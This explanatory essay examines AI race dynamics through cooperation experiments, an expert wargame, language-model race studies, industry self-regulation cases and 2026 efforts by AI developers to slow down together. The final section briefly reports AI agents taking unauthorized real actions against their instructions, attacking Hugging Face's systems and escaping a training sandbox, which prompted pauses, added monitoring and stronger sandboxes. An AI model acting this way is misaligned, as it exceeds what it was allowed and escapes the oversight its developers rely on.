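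In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), 266 New York University undergraduates played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers. A player got 50 points for defecting alone, 25 if both players defected and 12 for cooperating alone. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version. The chance of another round was either 50 or 75 percent. The students changed partners after each game. Each played between 23 and 77 games and earned about $26 on average.

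Cooperation can be an equilibrium in five of the six versions. The "trust needed" column shows the minimum probability a player must assign to a partner cooperating until betrayed, rather than always defecting, for cooperation to be worthwhile. The last two columns show how often students cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Chance of another round | Points for joint cooperation | Trust needed | Cooperated in their first game | Cooperated over all games |
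|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | Cooperating never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 50% | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 75% | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 75% | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 75% | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the version where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, 29 percent of students began a game by cooperating early in the session, but only about 6 percent did after 110 rounds. Cooperation also fell, from 31 to 22 percent, in the two versions where it can be an equilibrium but needs a lot of trust. It rose from 47 to 71 percent in the other three versions, although students in three of those nine sessions cooperated less in their last game than in their first. Only the most favourable version produced high cooperation in every session.

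Players may not cooperate even when cooperation can be an equilibrium, because always defecting is also an equilibrium, and experience affects which one they expect. In games with a 75 percent chance of another round and 40 points for joint cooperation, students were 34 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) later pooled many such experiments in a survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and again found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium.

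In the first game, students with a 75 percent chance of another round cooperated no more than those with a 50 percent chance. They needed practice to learn what a long relationship was worth. The first-game results may matter most for AI developers, because they can't practice by running the AI race dozens of times.

Developers do have some advantages over these students, who were anonymous and kept changing partners. In other experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, cooperation grew with experience when pairs stayed together, but not when players switched, and it was higher when players had better information about what others had done. The differences between versions are more useful than the exact percentages, which are a limited guide to how executives with billions of dollars at stake would behave. Similar students cooperated more than eight times as often under the best conditions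 as under the worst.

### Paying to punish

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a cheat only by defecting too. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) studied punishment aimed at one person. It begins with the queues at American petrol stations in 1979, where drivers got into fistfights with people who pushed in, and someone shot a motorist dead for it. People who attack a queue jumper will probably never meet that person again, so they can't expect better treatment next time. Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the more likely motive.

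In one experiment, 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so giving one cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but left the group as a whole 0.6 better off. The students knew there would be ten rounds.

In some sets of ten rounds, the students could also see what each member had given and pay to punish any other member. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took away a tenth of the other player's earnings for that round. Further points cost progressively more. Because the players knew which round was last, selfish players would never punish or contribute. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens the students gave.

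| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of students in the stable groups gave everything they had. Without punishment, 53 percent of the same students gave nothing. A stable-group member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others lost, on average, about two thirds of that round's earnings. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up experiment among players who knew they would never meet again.

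Punishment also uses up some of the gains it produces. In the changing groups, the higher contributions were worth about 4.7 tokens per player per round. Each punishment point took a combined 3.7 tokens or so from the punisher and the person punished, so a little more than one point per player per round would cancel the whole gain.

The experiment shows that many people will pay to enforce a norm even when they have nothing to gain, which standard theory doesn't predict. But the students could see exactly who had given too little and punish only that person, and both are much harder for AI developers. The closest real equivalent may be engineers who turn down a job at a careless company, since they accept a personal loss to penalise one developer.

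### A disaster that everyone shares

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that added the risk of a catastrophe to the common fund. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each member of a group of six started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target was €120, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group reached it, the members kept whatever they hadn't given. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money.

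Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each level of risk. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

Some of the failures made financial sense. A player who gave an equal share of the target, €20, would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at the middle risk and €4 at a 90 percent risk. Groups facing a 10 percent risk were therefore better off missing the target. At 90 percent, equal contributions would have left each player with five times as much as no contributions, but half the groups still failed.

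### When nobody knows where the danger starts

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which players could communicate in a limited way before contributing. It put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The students then contributed by buying poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone suffered a large loss.

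In some versions, the students knew the number of chips needed and the size of the loss. In others, they knew only a range for one or both, and a spinning wheel picked the actual figure after they had contributed.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
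| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain about the threshold, even when everyone knew that a disaster would cost them exactly €15. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not reduce cooperation.

When the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each, the tenth player decides whether the group reaches it. Buying nothing would save that player €6 but cause a loss of €15, so the game is an assurance game.

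When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the chip's usual €0.05 return but pays €1 for it. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each player would have been €14 better off than if nobody had bought any.

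The uncertain threshold also made promises less reliable. When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but about four fifths bought fewer when they didn't know it. The two groups that failed despite knowing both the threshold and the loss did so because one member in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

This experiment is closely relevant to AI because nobody knows how fast is too fast. A developer that delays a model by a month takes the whole loss from the delay, while any reduction in the chance of disaster is small and shared with everyone. Agreeing that a catastrophe would be terrible doesn't change that. Better evidence about which capabilities are dangerous could help more, if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds. With the experiment's payoffs, the expensive chips would be worth their price to an individual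 if that range were about 16 chips wide instead of 100.

Negotiators can't solve the problem just by setting a limit, because exceeding it wouldn't by itself cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the payoffs in other ways, such as restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement.

A much larger disaster could also restore cooperation. If the loss were at least €95 instead of €15, a player would gain by buying the last expensive chip as long as the others had bought all of theirs. Leaders who think an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a delay might therefore hold back together even without knowing where the danger starts. They would still need to trust each other, because one player's chips can't prevent the disaster if nobody else contributes.

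### Experts playing the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Usually, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

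*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

The companies nearly always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it until they were close to the finish. Governments and companies stole each other's research. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from winning. Several teams often finished on the same turn, and dice rolls then determined whether each team's system was safe. No team delayed its most advanced system because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

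The parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party in private whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one tried to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put effort into verification. When the two governments waited until the end of the game to negotiate, they rarely reached terms that satisfied both.

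Games had the best chance of ending well when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and signed treaties with rigorous verification. Cooperation usually depended on governments taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that the United States and China would have to guarantee each other's independence, because a government that expects to lose its independence may go to war first. Even when everyone kept an agreement, the players typically had to roll dice at the end to find out whether the AI was safe.

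The game's rules and facilitators produced some of this behaviour. Each team had its own conditions for victory, and companies got ahead of governments by default. The three facilitators who supplied the evidence had helped design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed the game's stories in particular directions. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't count how often teams cheated. The format may also partly explain the refusal to delay, since a team on its last turn won't get another chance to use a safer system.

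Knowledgeable players can still reveal moves that a payoff table leaves out, such as sabotage by the losing side. But seeing a move in many games doesn't show how likely it is in reality, because players who start a war in a game face no voters, shareholders or casualties.

### An AI race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies with money at stake. In each round, a player could choose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and the two shared it if they were level.

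A winner who had taken risks could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent, where two players who always did so could expect about 7 each, compared with 59 each if they always chose Safe. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks didn't predict who would choose Unsafe.

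A rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This looks more like an assurance game, where players race if they expect their rival to, than a prisoner's dilemma, where they race regardless, although the payoffs in every round favoured Unsafe.

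The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates instead link a lead to slightly more risk-taking. Domingos and Han found these patterns only in exploratory analyses, after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

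The rules gave trailing players a reason to gamble. A player who lost the race never faced the risk of disaster, however often they had chosen Unsafe, so gambling to catch up was dangerous only if they went on to win. One player's disaster also could not hurt the other, as it could in an AI race. Milinski's and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments included a shared disaster, but no race.

### Language models as players

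Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven language models the same two-player race and added versions with three to five players. A model can give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game, so they first asked 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that did well on the rules could still get the state of the race or the payoff of a choice wrong.

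The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the form of its answers could change what it did later, even though the rules stayed the same. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk, to a rival's last move or to falling behind. An average across language models would hide most of these differences.

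Adding competitors had no consistent effect in races with three to five players. The results depended on the model, and the effect of a player's position could also vary with the personality the researchers had assigned to that player. Payoffs also changed with group size. When everyone chose Safe, each player gained 1 per round in a two-player race but lost 0.2 per round in a five-player race. A change in behaviour could therefore be due to the lower payoff for safety rather than the extra rivals.

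Pham and colleagues don't treat the models as substitutes for people, and they cite a market simulation in which language models used a narrower range of strategies than human players. The models are also a poor guide to what an executive would do, because they have no company to lose and may be imitating what people have written about races. Simulations like these cost little, so researchers can try many rules before testing the most promising ones on people. We could learn more about real races from them if developers let AI agents make some of the decisions in those races, but the findings would apply only to the models and instructions tested.

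## Have competing industries kept shared safety standards?

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't keep cutting safety tests until none are left. Askell and colleagues credit regulation, liability, the market and rules that an industry sets for itself for this.

### What makes companies pay for their failures

A company needs official approval before it can sell a new drug, so skipping the trials won't get it to market first. In the original payoff table, this rule removes the payoff of 5 that a developer gets by releasing alone. Lawsuits and lost sales add to the cost of any fault the trials miss.

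Askell and colleagues call this the most plausible explanation, but they don't test it. They allow that building a big lead may be a poor strategy in some industries, in which case drug companies may be less tempted to rush than they seem. They also cite similar worries about haste in the use of nanotechnology in food, a newer field.

They expect these forces to be weaker for AI, partly because buyers can't judge a model's safety and much of the harm falls on outsiders. The company that built a model may not know how safe it is either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it would pay for every accident. Regulators who can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lenient, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Victims may also not know whom to sue when many companies contribute to a harm, such as people losing trust in what they read online.

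A worthwhile precaution can also be unprofitable if a company couldn't pay for all the harm from a huge accident. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the company that caused it is worth $10 billion. A precaution costing $200 million would reduce the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, this would prevent $1 billion of harm but save the company only $100 million. A company that cared only about profit would skip the precaution.

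### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Self-regulation might fill some of these gaps, and US nuclear power is the best-known case in which it seems to have worked. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran US reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) calls the accident the industry's first significant wake-up call and says it exposed fundamental problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety.

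The operators had a selfish reason to care about each other's plants. They supported INPO because they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, also points to insurance. He argues that the federal Price-Anderson Act had made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", and that the operators grasped this only after the accident.

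INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, who can recognise a badly run plant. According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the inspections have force because the inspectors brief the company's chief executive, use blunt language, give the plant a numerical grade and follow up on the problems they found. The results are confidential, which probably makes operators more willing to admit faults but also keeps the public from checking the grades.

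INPO had no legal authority over the operators, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes. It relied on pressure from the rest of the industry and on insurance. Ellis also lists a plant's insurance rates among the ways INPO could influence operators, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The NRC did have the legal power to inspect plants, fine companies that broke its rules and order a reactor to close. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked a fine or a shutdown as well as their disapproval.

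Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation. It's hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC was regulating the same plants. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to both bodies, the operators' own safety culture, and a change in how the NRC weighs risks.

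The two bodies together still missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Congressional auditors said the NRC needed to act more aggressively, in a report included in the record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing on the case. The industry also proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with assessments by the companies themselves, a plan that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017) criticises.

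The operators also had less reason to cut corners than most companies. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between operators. An electricity company with its own territory and regulated prices couldn't win another company's customers by skipping maintenance, so the operators shared the danger of an accident but weren't in much of a race.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

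Chemical companies had a similar scare in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too.

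In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, started a programme called Responsible Care. Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the argument that it began as an attempt to head off "an avalanche of regulation". Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which included more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. They called for a continuing reduction in waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the programme did not require outside checks. One board member described the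 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the Responsible Care programme. To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox examined the toxic emissions that 3,606 US chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and part of the industry. Responsible Care included 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

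The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier for their size and type of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference appears only when the analysis accounts for how dirty each company was at the start. In the raw figures, the two groups improved at almost the same rate. Dirty companies usually improve faster than clean ones, so the members should have improved faster.

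This well-known result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time, and they describe it as "weakly supported". Their comparison of the years before and after the programme began is more convincing. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, and this gap remained significant under the stricter method.

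King and Lenox think some companies used the programme as a smokescreen. A company with a poor record could join, look like the careful members and face less pressure to change. This was possible because the association wanted to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by improving either the companies' conduct or the public's opinion of them. Alternatively, the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. It may also have improved things that emissions don't measure, such as planning for emergencies. Total toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so the industry was improving, though the programme seems to have contributed little to its own members' progress.

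The association later tightened the rules. By 2002, it had introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, and Basta describes later versions with compulsory audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited the study with a direct role in reforming the programme.

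### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike chemical companies, which had weak rules of their own, aircraft makers had strict official rules, and a regulator had to approve each new design. Boeing still cut corners under pressure from a rival. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

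In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, which it said would use up to 15 percent less fuel. The next month, Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the old 737, and that a completely new plane was probably the right answer. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, later called the MAX. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

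Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the plane's electronics to save money, and considered cutting thousands more from flight tests and simulator work. In 2018, a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, told a manager that the armed forces would have stopped production over safety problems like those he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation.

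Boeing was also determined that pilots of the previous 737 should be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which takes time and costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the regulator required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

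This gave Boeing a reason to play down new software called MCAS. The larger engines had changed how the plane handled, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when this happened and described the result as "catastrophic". In their guidance, federal regulators assume that pilots will react within four seconds.

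In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and training. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee's staff couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

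The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. The FAA did its own detailed analysis of the software only after this crash. In December, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

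By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing almost $19 billion. Had Boeing foreseen that loss, saving $391 million on the Southwest contract would have made sense only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than about 2 percentage points. The eventual penalty was big enough to deter a company that understood the risk. But while the discount was written into the contract, colleagues dismissed the danger when engineers raised it, and liability couldn't correct that mistake until people had died.

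Competition with Airbus only partly explains what happened at Boeing. Current and former employees told the committee's staff that financial goals had gradually displaced engineering ones since a merger in 1997. Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing. The report gives no sign that Airbus cut its own safety work in response, so it doesn't describe a full race to the bottom. Boeing behaved more like the trailing team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking risks to catch up.

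### Inspectors with power behind them

The table below compares the three cases. Responsible Care appears as it was in the 1990s, before the reforms.

| | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies involved** | Fewer than in Responsible Care | 130 to 160 members, among about 1,500 companies | Boeing and one main rival |
| **Shared reputation** | Strong | Strong | Weaker, since buyers could turn to Airbus |
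| **Who checked** | Experienced operators from outside the plant, and the NRC | The companies themselves | Mostly Boeing's own employees, on the FAA's behalf |
| **Penalties** | Peer pressure, insurance costs, fines and closure | Expulsion, which the association never used | The FAA could withhold approval but didn't |
| **State's role** | Ready to step in | Didn't enforce the codes | Relied heavily on the company |

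Having few competitors wasn't enough to protect safety standards, since Boeing had only one serious rival. A shared reputation gave chemical companies a reason to start a programme, but not to keep its promises. As in Olson's large groups, each company could leave the effort to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also describes this problem. A regulator with strong legal powers wasn't enough either, because the FAA lacked information it needed about MCAS.

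Unlike the other two, the nuclear operators had competent inspectors from outside the company and someone willing to act on what they found. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties, because a trade association may be unwilling to punish its own members and competition law may not let it. This also fits the theory of repeated games.

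Three cases can't prove the point, especially as the successful one also had the least competition. But others have drawn the same lesson. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any new body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The oil industry's trade association planned a safety programme with independent auditors, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog.

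### Old industries and a new technology

One objection to these comparisons is that reactors, chemical plants and airliners were mature products with known hazards. An INPO inspector could draw on years of running similar plants. Nobody has comparable experience with the most advanced AI models, and developers replace them so often that an inspector's knowledge may soon become outdated. A numerical grade would also mean much less without agreement on what makes a model safe.

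The objection is strong for the nuclear case. Outside inspectors at an AI company could still check whether it ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but they'd be less able to say whether those were the right tests. Regulators have the same problem. They can require a drug company to show in a trial that a medicine works safely, but a trial of an AI model may not reveal what the model will do in a situation nobody thought to test.

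This argument is less persuasive for Boeing. The 737 was half a century old, but the danger came from new software that interacted badly with the plane's sensors and pilots. Boeing had evidence of the danger from its own simulator six years before the first crash. Better science wouldn't have helped much if that evidence had still stayed inside the company. Experience with reactors also didn't prevent the failures that led to Three Mile Island.

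The timing of these reforms is more worrying for AI. The nuclear operators founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident, the chemical companies started Responsible Care after Bhopal, and Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots only after two crashes. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but released little radiation. The first serious AI accident may do more harm, and AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. They would need to set up outside inspection, with real penalties, before an accident persuaded them that they needed it.

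## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down together?

When the idea of a joint slowdown took hold in mid-2026, two leading developers had already made their caution depend on their rivals'. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A news story, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), quotes the conditions: before adjusting, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

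A developer that always keeps its safety standard a little above its rivals' can't start a race to the bottom, but it can join one. Suppose several developers have a standard of 90, and one without such a rule drops to 40. The others could all fall to 45 without breaking their rules. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the condition is met, and the risk it adds may look small beside the danger a careless rival has already created.

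Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

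Anthropic kept a weaker duty, quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. While the company has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead is gone. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race, a developer under this rule can be only as careful as its lead allows. A developer two months ahead has two months for extra safety work, but none once its rivals catch up.

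### A call, a petition and the first pauses

In its report *When AI Builds Itself* (4 June 2026), Anthropic warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. It called on the world's leading developers to slow down or pause temporarily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

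The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. The signers wrote that countries, like companies, are under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world doesn't have them yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a later slowdown, not to start one now.

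Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. In an assurance game, developers need to know that the others want a slowdown too. A public list of names helps them learn this, although most signatories can't commit their employers to anything.

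Developers paused some work that summer, but only after accidents. Anthropic found that its models, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, had taken real actions against their instructions. One of them had kept believing it was in a simulation, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training while it added monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the sealed systems where it trains and tests models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped work on new features. OpenAI paused some training too.

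Some people in the industry credited the petition for the pauses. The commentator Roon asked whether this was a success for pacing, and suggested that next time developers should act before they lose control of anything. But the accidents explain the pauses at least as well. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, so its pause is weak evidence that it would hold back to honor an agreement.

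### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on Saturday, 12 September. By Berkowitz's account, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12.30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

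Amodei had set out three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 models were capable enough for researchers to learn from, but they could also help build their successors faster.

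The endorsements were much vaguer than the plan. Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted the aim, but in the words Berkowitz quotes, none of them named a speed, a date or a limit. Amodei made the only specific promise that day, to let the evaluators in. So the four companies had announced a shared intention but had not yet said what would count as breaking it.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI had another accident that month when an agent escaped from a training sandbox. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).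 OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The fourth came out on 18 November. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

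Releases are a poor measure of pace, because a model that goes on sale in October may have finished training before the September announcements. Google DeepMind also hadn't promised to release fewer models. But the releases show that none of these three companies had stopped competing for customers.

On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models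 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), and adopted its 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve later ones.

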